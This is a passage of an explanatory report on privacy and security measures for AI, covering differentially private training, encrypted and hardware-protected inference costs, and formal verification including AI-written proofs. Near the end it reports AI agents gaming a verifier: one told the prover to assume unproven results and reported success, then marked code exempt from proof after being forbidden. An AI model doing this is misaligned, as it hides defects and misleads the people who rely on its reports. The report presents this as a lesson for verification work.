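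Compared with most AI products, VaultGemma is a research release: Google published it without the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Its model card, *vaultgemma-1b*, suggests that developers in fields such as healthcare and finance could fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data, and warns that it may perform worse than models of similar size trained without differential privacy.

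### Results from 2026

Research published in 2026 gives little sign that the gap has narrowed, and it shows another drawback. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles. They used another model to split each article into claims and check them against the real Wikipedia page.

On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, the figures were 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 on science even though it had probably trained on the Wikipedia articles, which were all written after GPT-2 was released.

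Fine-tuning is a more realistic use of differential privacy for most companies, since few can afford to train a large model from scratch. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were new to it. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8% with an ε of 16, and with an ε of 8 the share was 31.6%, no better than before. On science topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share from 52.1% to 56.1%, and both private versions reached about 53.5%.

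Private fine-tuning lost two to six percentage points, which was most of the improvement the developer wanted from fine-tuning. Even so, an ε of 16 places almost no formal limit on what an observer could learn. On AI topics, the difference at that ε was small enough that chance might explain it, but five graduate students who checked a sample by hand also found more errors from the private model. In the better articles, the real Wikipedia page supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

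Privately fine-tuned models often did better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, while getting more facts wrong. Researchers who judged private models mainly by perplexity may therefore have underestimated the damage. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise added during private training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

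Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge. It may therefore suit products whose models need to learn a style or habit that recurs throughout the data, rather than particular facts. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to a code-suggestion tool, which could be one such product.

VaultGemma still seems to be the standard example of a model trained privately from scratch. In November 2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* used it as that example, alongside three ordinary models. Ordinary models have improved a great deal since VaultGemma's release, so the number of years by which private models lag behind them has probably grown. A company may have trained a better private model without publishing it.

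### Deciding what to protect

Developers must decide what counts as one entry in the definition, and faster chips would not settle that. VaultGemma protects individual sequences, but people want protection for themselves, and their data is spread over many documents. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can usually supply one that appears in many. It might therefore be able to supply an address that appears on 40 web pages.

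Even a single page may get less protection than the reported ε suggests. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. In the worst case, the ε for all seven copies together is seven times as large, or 14, and the observer's 1% suspicion could rise to 99.99%.

Sinha and McKenna agree that protecting whole users would be better where a developer knows which data belongs to whom. Desfontaines calls this "fundamentally impossible" for text collected from the open web. A news story may describe a dozen people, none of whom wrote it, and a forum post may have no name on it.

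A company that trains on its own customers' messages can at least link them to accounts, but a customer can write any number of messages. Amin and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often avoid this problem by protecting each record rather than everything a person wrote. But if each message is protected with an ε of 2, the guarantee for someone who wrote 50 messages could be as weak as an ε of 100.

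Companies must choose more than the unit of protection. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* gives the example of a retailer that wants to share sales data. The retailer has to decide which datasets to cover, whether to protect transactions, customers, products or shops, and whether to protect prices and customers' ages too. It must also choose a technical definition of privacy, and researchers have published more than 200 variants of differential privacy. Each choice changes what ε means, so two companies that both advertise an ε of 2 may offer very different protection.

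The same paper argues that anonymisation, including differential privacy, works only when the insight a company wants is much broader than the unit it protects. Disease rates in a large city and Apple's statistics on how people use their devices meet this condition, but someone's exact location and a chatbot's memory of a particular customer do not. Small companies are also at a disadvantage, because hiding one customer among ten requires far more noise, relative to the data, than hiding one among 10 million.

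Even a company that has settled all this must still choose a value for ε. NIST, the US standards institute, says that researchers have recommended values around 1 but that there is no consensus. Abadi and colleagues described single-digit values as "modest", yet an ε of 8 would let a 1% suspicion rise to 97%. In March 2025 NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge software vendors' claims. NIST considers the technology relatively mature but says that a lack of standards still hinders adoption.

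The lack of a standard for ε probably matters less to a company that wants to reduce its risk than to one that wants credit for reducing it. An engineer can set ε to 2 and get real protection, but customers and courts have no accepted value to compare it with.

### Whether a weak guarantee still helps

Some engineers would reply that a large ε can still prevent most leaks, because real attackers know far less than the definition assumes. McKenna and colleagues cite evidence for this. They say an ε of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against someone trying to find out whether a person's data was used, but in earlier studies they cite, even larger values stopped attackers from reconstructing the data itself. Reconstruction is harder because the attacker must recover a whole passage or image rather than answer a yes-or-no question.

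Ramesh and colleagues measured this more directly by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared only once per pass. At an ε of 1,311, it learned only facts that appeared several times per pass. At an ε of 13 or below, it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The experiment used a small, old model and only five facts at each frequency. Still, training processes a private phone number that appears once in much the same way as a rare fact, so noise that makes a model worse at learning rare facts should also make it less likely to leak phone numbers.

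Amin and colleagues object that if a company relies on such tests, it is unclear what the mathematics adds. A weak guarantee (a large ε) also covers procedures that nobody would accept. For example, a program could publish everyone's answer to an embarrassing yes-or-no question, reversing each answer with a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²¹. This program satisfies an ε of 50, but practically every answer it publishes is true. A developer who chooses a large ε therefore has to attack the finished model to find out what it leaks, just as a developer who only removed duplicates and filtered the output would.

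McKenna and colleagues found that even at an ε of 1,000, which gives only a weak privacy guarantee, the best balance between model size and training data was closer to the balance at an ε of 1 than to the one for ordinary training. A company that relaxed ε that far would give up any meaningful formal guarantee and still have to train a smaller model on much more text.

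## Measurements of secure computation: encrypted and hardware-protected AI

Differential privacy protects people whose data went into training, but not the patient notes that a hospital sends to a finished model. Secure computation can protect those notes, though its three main forms differ greatly in overhead.

A language model first processes the whole prompt, then generates its reply one token at a time. Each new token requires a pass through all the model's layers, and the model caches earlier results to avoid repeating work. The layers mostly multiply large tables of numbers, with non-linear steps in between, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. According to *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026), three models with roughly 7 billion parameters take about 0.048 seconds per new token on ordinary data with 1,000 tokens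 of context. That is about 21 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

### Splitting the data between servers

Multiparty computation relies on two or more servers, ideally run by different organisations. Suppose a customer wants two servers to calculate with the number 7 without either of them learning it. The customer's computer picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 58, and sends it to server A. It sends 49 to server B, because 58 + 49 = 107 and only the last two digits count. Neither number alone reveals anything about the 7.

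The customer splits the number 5 into 91 and 14 in the same way. To add the two secrets, each server adds its own shares, without needing to exchange messages with the other. Server A gets 149, which becomes 49 when the hundreds digit is dropped, and server B gets 63. These add up to 112, which becomes 12, the correct answer.

Multiplication is harder. The product of (58 + 49) and (91 + 14) includes 58 × 14 and 49 × 91, and each of these needs a number from both servers. If the servers simply swapped shares, they would learn the secrets. The usual solution uses two random numbers, a and b, and their product, which someone has prepared in advance and split between the servers. For secrets x and y:

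xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

If a is 3 and b is 8, the servers exchange messages to find that x − a is 4 and y − b is −3. These differences reveal nothing about x and y as long as a and b stay secret. The product is 24 + 32 − 9 − 12 = 35, and each server can calculate its share of that sum alone. Every multiplication needs fresh random numbers, because reusing them would reveal the difference between two secrets.

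The servers can handle a whole table of multiplications in one exchange, but softmax and other non-linear steps need many exchanges, one after another. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that cryptography therefore reverses the usual pattern, and steps that need few resources on ordinary data become the demanding ones.

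*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) took about five minutes per token to run LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran the same model on two recent graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models), one for each server. A pass over 16 tokens took 5.6 seconds, and one over 64 tokens took 8.9 seconds.

Those times exclude preparation. One pass over 64 tokens used up 134 GB of random numbers and keys prepared in advance, which would take more than two minutes to deliver at 1 GB per second. If every new token needed another pass of that size, a 200-token reply would take half an hour and use up about 27 TB of them.

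The two GPUs also had a much faster connection than separate companies would normally have. For BERT-base, an older model with about 110 million parameters, a pass over 128 tokens took 1.1 seconds in the test. Ma and colleagues project 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds on a slower one where a round trip (a message and its reply) takes 4 milliseconds. Their figures imply about 1,100 round trips per pass. A round trip between continents can take 100 milliseconds, so the waiting alone would take almost two minutes.

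Customers must also trust the two operators not to combine their shares. Most published systems also assume that every server follows the protocol. Das and colleagues counted 55 of 62 systems that make this assumption, including systems based on homomorphic encryption.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server and no messages during the calculation. Its difficulty is noise, the small random amount that encryption adds to hide each number.

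In a toy version, the secret key is 1,001. The customer encrypts a 1 as a multiple of 1,001 plus a small odd number, and a 0 as a multiple of 1,001 plus a small even number. Both 5,012 (5 × 1,001 + 7) and 2,011 (2 × 1,001 + 9) are encryptions of 1. To decrypt, the customer divides by 1,001 and checks whether the remainder is odd.

A server without the key can still multiply 5,012 by 2,011. The remainder becomes 7 × 9, or 63, which is odd, so the result correctly decrypts to 1. Multiplying by 2,011 again raises the remainder to 567. Multiplying once more by 5,012 raises it to 3,969, which is larger than the key, so the customer's division leaves 966. Because 966 is even, the customer reads 0 instead of 1. Addition also increases the noise, but much more slowly.

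Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which works on approximate decimal numbers and packs thousands of them into one encrypted block. CKKS has a similar limit, which is about 13 multiplications in a row on a block in the configuration that *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses.

Bootstrapping gets around the limit. The server runs the decryption procedure on the still-encrypted block, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same numbers, with room for more multiplications. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one bootstrap takes about 19 milliseconds on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. But in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), the smallest version of GPT-2 needed 11,751 bootstraps for a single token before optimisation and 1,072 after.

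Non-linear steps use up multiplications quickly. CKKS can only add and multiply, but softmax requires exponentials and division. Developers replace these with polynomials that approximate them within a chosen range. A wider range needs a longer polynomial, and so more bootstrapping. Language models need a wide range because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, altered the model beforehand to shrink those values.

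Yu and colleagues timed one softmax over 1,024 values on an ordinary processor. The standard method took 149 seconds when the inputs ranged from −16 to 16, and 234 seconds when they ranged from −32 to 32. Their own method, which hands the division to a second encryption scheme, took 51 and 70 seconds. A faster softmax would help some systems much more than others. Yu and colleagues found that non-linear steps took more than 70% of the time to generate a token in *Cachemir* (2026), one of the leading systems. In *MOAI* (2026), however, most of the time goes to matrix multiplication. The operations listed for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, add up to about 24 seconds per layer, and matrix multiplication takes 18 of those.

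The fastest results for a model of this size come from You et al. With a prompt of 128 private tokens, Llama-3-8B took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Fan et al., whose code is public, needed 366 seconds on one H100. These times cover only prompt processing.

The server cannot see which token the model has chosen, so to generate the rest of the reply, it must either send the encrypted result back to the customer for each token or make the choice under encryption. *Static Bootstrap Placement* made the choice under encryption for GPT-2, so that the customer could go offline. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each later token took 544 seconds. For Llama-3-8B, the paper projects that bootstrapping alone would take 26 minutes per token.

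Encryption seems to reduce speed more than accuracy. Yu and colleagues report that their method raised perplexity by only 1.4% on average. But there is little evidence on larger models. *Cerium* (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions because its system could process too few tokens for the standard benchmarks.

### Processing readable data inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment avoids these calculations because the model works on readable data inside the protected hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs.

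When the server starts, before the customer sends any data, the Intel processor sets aside a region of memory and encrypts it with keys that the operator's software never receives. It also measures the software loaded there by calculating a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the code. The processor signs this fingerprint with a key that traces back to Intel, and the GPU produces a similar report that traces back to NVIDIA.

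The customer's device checks both signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects, a process called remote attestation. In a typical design, the signed statement also includes a public encryption key whose matching private key exists only inside the protected environment. The device uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection, then sends the prompt over it.

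Software inside the environment decrypts the prompt and passes it to the GPU over another encrypted link. The GPU runs the model normally, with no shares, noise or polynomials. The environment then encrypts the reply and sends it back, so the operator handles only encrypted traffic. Apple, Google and Meta have built private cloud services on this general idea.

Attestation lets the customer verify which software is running, but not whether it is safe. Someone still has to inspect the code and publish the fingerprint of a version that, for example, doesn't copy prompts to a log.

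### The overhead of protected GPUs

Nearly all the slowdown comes from moving data and instructions, since the calculations run at normal speed. Four sets of measurements from 2025 and 2026 differ considerably, mainly because they covered different workloads and software.

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that hardware protection reduced an H100's throughput by 4–8%, and by less with longer inputs or more simultaneous requests. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses on a rented Google Cloud machine, where total throughput fell by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. (Their paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the loss by the protected machine's throughput.) The first token also took 22% and 28% longer to arrive. With the larger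 model, the protected machine reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 without protection.

Asad and Grunseid tested NVIDIA's newer B200. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in reporting low overhead, but they ran every test with and without protection on the same machine and traced where the time went. Protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% on a well-configured system and by 30–40% with standard software.

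Hardware protection slows generation because each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. A common setup sends about 185 instructions per generation step, which adds more than 2 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. In a simplified test, it reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. The GPU also had to stop after every step while the processor collected the new token, but a software patch fixed that delay.

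Hardware protection still slows some workloads considerably. Training on eight GPUs ran 10–13% slower because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data. Companies that offer many rarely used models face a larger slowdown because they keep loading different models onto the same GPU. For this kind of use, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports 45–70% higher throughput on an unprotected H100 than on a protected one.

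| Method and source | Model and input | Hardware and network | Time | Approximate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty computation, Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, very fast link | 8.9 seconds per pass (one token) | 190 times |
| Homomorphic encryption, You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | One H100, no messages during calculation | 94.5 seconds for the prompt | 2,000 times |
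| Homomorphic encryption, You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | Eight H100s in one server | 25.3 seconds for the prompt | 530 times, on eight chips |
| Trusted execution environment, Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | One H100, cloud server | 0.040 seconds per token | 1.13 times |

The slowdown for the trusted execution environment comes from comparing the same machine with and without protection. The other slowdowns are rougher because their baseline, 0.048 seconds for an unprotected token, comes from a different test with a longer context. One survey cited by Das and colleagues gives a higher slowdown for homomorphic encryption, around 10,000 times.

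Comparisons between cryptographic systems are also less reliable than they look. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had directly comparable published results. The systems in the other pairs differed in what they kept secret, which parties had to be trusted, how much they changed the model, or which overheads were measured.

### What hardware protection gives up

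Homomorphic encryption keeps data confidential as long as a mathematical problem is as hard as researchers believe. A customer using a trusted execution environment must instead trust that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA designed the chip correctly and kept its signing keys safe, and has no practical way to check either.

In October 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat this protection. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers had extracted secret keys from fully updated machines with Intel and AMD processors, including keys used to sign attestations. They could also use those keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection. Two related attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* notes that the affected products are in use across AI, finance and defence.

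Stolen attestation keys are especially damaging because an attacker can use them to forge proof that a machine is protected. A customer's device could then accept the forged signature and send a patient's notes to an unprotected machine.

These attacks don't work over the internet, so protected hardware still defends against remote hackers and employees who never enter the data centre. It is weakest against whoever controls the building, who is often the operator the customer wanted to keep out. The attacks therefore matter little to a hospital that trusts its cloud company but worries about remote hackers, while a government that distrusts the company itself loses most of the protection it wanted.

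The cryptographic methods also have gaps. They usually reveal the length of the prompt, and Fan and colleagues assume that the server runs the model it is supposed to run. Attestation gives the customer some evidence that it does.

### Costs that the benchmarks leave out

AI companies normally monitor customers' inputs to catch people who use a model to commit fraud or write malicious software. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may make this harder. They suggest controlling who can use the service, limiting the number of requests and checking outputs where the system reveals them anyway. Checking outputs helps only if the company is allowed to see them, and they may be as sensitive as the inputs.

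*HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a filter for harmful prompts that runs on encrypted data. With additional encrypted computation, such a filter could block an answer. But the customer normally holds the only key, so the company would need another mechanism to find out that one account had sent 500 harmful prompts.

Trusted execution environments make monitoring easier. A filter inside the environment can scan the text at normal speed and send out only a warning, and attestation lets customers confirm that the agreed filter is running. Investigators still could not read the conversation to check whether a warning was a false alarm. They would also struggle to notice kinds of abuse that the filter's developers had not anticipated.

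Secure computation protects the paying customer, but here it conflicts with monitoring, which often protects outsiders, such as the targets of a fraud. In the adoption inequality, hiding the data reduces the expected cost of leaks but may raise the expected cost of misuse. A company that rejects secure computation for this reason may be acting responsibly, but a company that just wants to keep its access to customers' data could use the same argument.

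Debugging is also harder. NVIDIA disables some of its timing and profiling tools in protected mode because they could leak information about the data. Asad and Grunseid had to switch on a debug mode to trace individual instructions, which slowed the machine down. Engineers who receive a complaint about a bad answer can't look up the prompt that caused it unless the customer sends it.

Caching matters most for the cryptographic methods. Without a reusable cache, the server has to process the whole conversation again for every token. *CryptoGen* (2026), which keeps an encrypted cache, was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster per token than an older system without one. An ordinary service can also reuse stored results for a document that many customers ask about. With homomorphic encryption, each customer's copy is encrypted under a different key, so the server cannot detect that the documents match and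 reuse the results.

Encryption also makes batching difficult. Companies keep prices down by having one GPU process dozens of customers' requests in a single pass, but a server cannot ordinarily combine data encrypted under different customers' keys. Protected GPUs can still batch requests because the data is readable inside the protected environment. However, the customers then share that environment, so a software error could expose one customer's data to another.

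### What performance rules out

Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption are both too slow for large chatbots. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model anyone had run with conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024, while the largest commercial models have more than a trillion. They project that a model with 70 billion parameters would take minutes to hours per token. Even for a model with 8 billion parameters, the method from You and colleagues would have to double in speed about eleven times to match unprotected inference. Customers can't add the encryption themselves because, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out, the provider has to run the protocol.

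Secure computation is more practical for small models. You et al. ran BERT-base on 128 encrypted tokens in 15 seconds on one H100. At that speed, a hospital could sort about 1,900 short messages in an eight-hour night without showing them to the server's operator. Two banks could probably accept the few seconds that multiparty computation needs for a model of that size.

Performance does not rule out trusted execution environments, even for large models. In 2024, one developer interviewed by Klymenko and colleagues thought them impractical at scale, but later measurements of running costs don't support that view. A company that spends €5 million a year on GPUs would need about €1 million of extra capacity if protection reduced throughput by 17%, and about €150,000 if it reduced throughput by 3%. Homomorphic encryption, with a slowdown of 2,000 times, would cost the same company €10 billion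 a year. When a vendor that serves hospitals or banks leaves out hardware protection, the more likely reasons are the engineering work, the loss of monitoring, doubts about the chips or a lack of requests from customers.

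## Measurements of formal verification: what can be proved, and at what price

Even when attestation confirms that a hospital's patient notes are going to the right software, a bug in that software could leak them. Formal verification can rule out many such bugs.

Developers can apply formal verification to the ordinary software around an AI model, such as the operating system, encryption and access controls. People wrote that software and can read it. Developers can also try to verify the trained model, but its behaviour depends on millions or billions of parameters that nobody chose individually. Proofs about software became much cheaper in 2026, while proofs about models still cover only fairly small networks and narrow properties.

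### Proving a property of a model

Many proofs about neural networks concern robustness. Suppose a network correctly labels a small photograph of a lorry. A robustness property might require the label to stay the same when each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, changes by at most 2. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the number of altered versions has more than 2,000 digits, far too many for anyone to test them all.

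A verifier handles infinitely many inputs together by calculating with ranges. Suppose an artificial neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the smallest possible result is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The output therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.1 for every input in these ranges, which proves, for example, that it never exceeds 1.2.

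In deeper networks the ranges become too wide, because the method calculates each neuron's range separately even though neurons share inputs. Suppose a second neuron computes max(0, a + b), which has a range of [0.5, 0.9], and the next layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. Calculating with ranges gives [−0.4, 0.6]. But the result can never reach 0.6, because the first neuron reaches 1.1 only when a is 0.6, and the second falls to 0.5 only when a is 0.4. The true range is [−0.2, 0.4]. A verifier using this method could not prove that the result stays at or below 0.5, even though it does. Each further layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, and eventually the method can't prove anything useful.

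The verifier can prove the property by considering values of a below and above 0.5 separately, which lowers the upper limits to 0.4 and 0.5. Verifiers also split on whether a neuron called a ReLU outputs zero or passes a positive number through, and 30 ReLUs allow about a billion combinations.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows how to do it quickly in every case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one researcher turned 100 random logic puzzles into ReLU networks. A permitted input produces an output of at least 1 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast and exact would also solve every such puzzle quickly. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers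 can still be fast on many networks that people use.

### What the 2026 competition covered

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run researchers' neural network verifiers on the same problems. The main track in July 2026 had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the required property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182, solving 94% in total. That rate doesn't apply to networks in general, because the researchers who proposed the problems chose them partly to suit the tools and the time limits.

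| Network in the competition | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel value and all 150,528 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1 step in 255 to every colour value |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice to turn obeys up to ten rules |
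| A classifier of sentences | 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence stay in the same class |
| A drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable |

The largest commercial language models have more than a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The competition's transformers are a fairer comparison because they share language models' basic design, and the largest language models are about 13 million times their size. Designers shrank these transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the models labelled only about 60% of images correctly.

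The sentence classifier comes closest to a chatbot safeguard. One version detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and another sorts medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small classifier works on a version shortened to 30 numbers. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model. It also applies only to sentences whose numbers fall within a box drawn around paraphrases the researchers generated, so a new wording of the same question may fall outside it.

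Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues tested such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network labelled 83.5% of the photographs correctly, compared with more than 95% for ordinary networks. The verifier could prove that 66.0% were both labelled correctly and robust to changes of up to 2 steps in 255 in their pixel values. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Verifying a model therefore raises both C and D, the profit lost on a worse product, in the adoption inequality.

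The verifiers also produce errors. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants for ordinary software already do.

### The price of a verified kernel

The best-known figures for the effort of verifying software come from seL4, an operating system core whose proof researchers completed in 2009. The proof took 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C code. Published figures for the labour differ because they count different things. Heiser's *seL4* (2026) gives 11 person-years for proving that the code matches its specification, excluding reusable tools. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) cites about 20 person-years of proof effort. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built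 seL4, puts the total at about 25, including design and programming.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, uses the middle figure to calculate half a person-day of work and 23 lines of proof per line of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. According to Heiser, the work also grows with roughly the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long could take a hundred times the work unless engineers can divide it into independent parts.

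Kleppmann concludes that bugs in most systems cost less than proofs would. This is the simplest form of the cost explanation for missing safeguards, though the comparison depends on whose losses the company counts. Heiser adds that verifying seL4 took no more effort than conventional engineering for critical systems, but that the effort is justified only for a component many products can reuse. Some companies have found such uses. NIO has built seL4 into electric cars since 2024, and Amazon runs automated solvers a billion times a day in the security controls of its S3 storage service, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*.

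### Proofs written by AI

AI can now do much of the proof work that made seL4 expensive. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that a small, 7-billion-parameter model proved 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27%, by GPT-4 on a different set of theorems.

Larger models soon did much better. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) used Iris, a framework for proving that programs work correctly when several processes share memory. They deleted the human-written proofs of 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results), left the statements in place and asked Claude Opus 4.7 for new proofs. The proof assistant Coq either accepted each attempt or reported the step that failed, and the model could retry up to 30 times. The model proved every lemma in about 380 hours, 79% of them at the first attempt.

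Claude may have seen some of the original proofs in training, but it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, another proof assistant. A more serious limitation is that human experts had already broken the work into lemmas and stated each one, which is a large part of designing a proof.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, started from written standards instead. AI agents produced nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software, and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions about it. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents on one encryption scheme, while comparable work had taken a junior developer about six weeks. He estimates from this single comparison that supervision took 20 to 40 times less labour than verification by hand. That scheme and two other components took a total of about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model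 fees.

Most of Philipp's proofs establish less than seL4's. They rule out crashes and memory errors, but only a few components have proofs that their code computes the right answer.

The largest software project so far has a similar limit. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, 900 times as many as the original proof of seL4, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the specifications came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random data to see whether it crashes. The project turned each test into a statement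 that no input up to 64 MB would cause a failure, and Claude proved it. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

Other projects have needed even less human work. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that chose what to specify as well as what to prove. With almost no human help, they produced more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

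Mathematics gives the clearest sign that writing proofs is no longer the main limit. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Checking such a proof is also quick. One independent program checked all of it in under 28 minutes in tests reported in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

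### Correct proofs of incomplete specifications

Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so the people who checked the proof only had to confirm that it ended in exactly that statement. Software developers rarely have a vetted statement to check against, so somebody has to write one first. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and assumptions become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but Philipp's experience supports their argument.

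His agents wrote code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely. The code combined two values in the wrong order when deriving its encryption keys. The code still passed every proof because nobody had specified the order, and it completed the opening exchange with a standard SSH program. The error appeared only when the first encrypted packet failed.

The agents also cheated. When one agent could not complete some proofs, it inserted instructions for the prover to assume the results, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent marked parts of the code as exempt from proof. He caught both by reading the code, and could not fully automate the check because some exemptions are legitimate. Verification therefore still requires review by someone who understands both the prover and the product.

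Errors can also come from code outside the verified part. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had Claude search for bugs in a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. In 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program depends on. It also crashed an unverified part of the library.

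AI can also help write specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.62 per program, and contrasts this with a five-month manual project on one real program. But a model that infers the specification from the code may describe a bug as intended behaviour, so someone still has to decide what the program should do.

Deciding what the specification should say is manageable for a compression library, whose users want to get back the file they put in, but nobody knows how to do it for a chatbot that should do no harm. The same paragraph about the largest safe dose of a painkiller could help a nurse and endanger someone planning an overdose. Which happens depends on the reader's intentions and on later events, and neither appears in the text that a verifier could examine. A specification could ban certain words or topics, but then the proof would show only that the chatbot avoids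 them. Writing about seL4, Heiser makes the general point that people's expectations of a system are informal, so no proof can show that a specification captures all of them.

A proof also depends on its model of the world. The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as documented, so they do not cover an attacker who tampers with the chip. They also do not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations. In the 2026 competition, the drone controller's designers made verification easier by replacing the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them, for a drone that moves in only two dimensions. A successful proof shows that the controller keeps this modelled drone stable, but flight tests are needed to show whether it keeps a real one stable in a crosswind.

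### The argument over guaranteed safe AI

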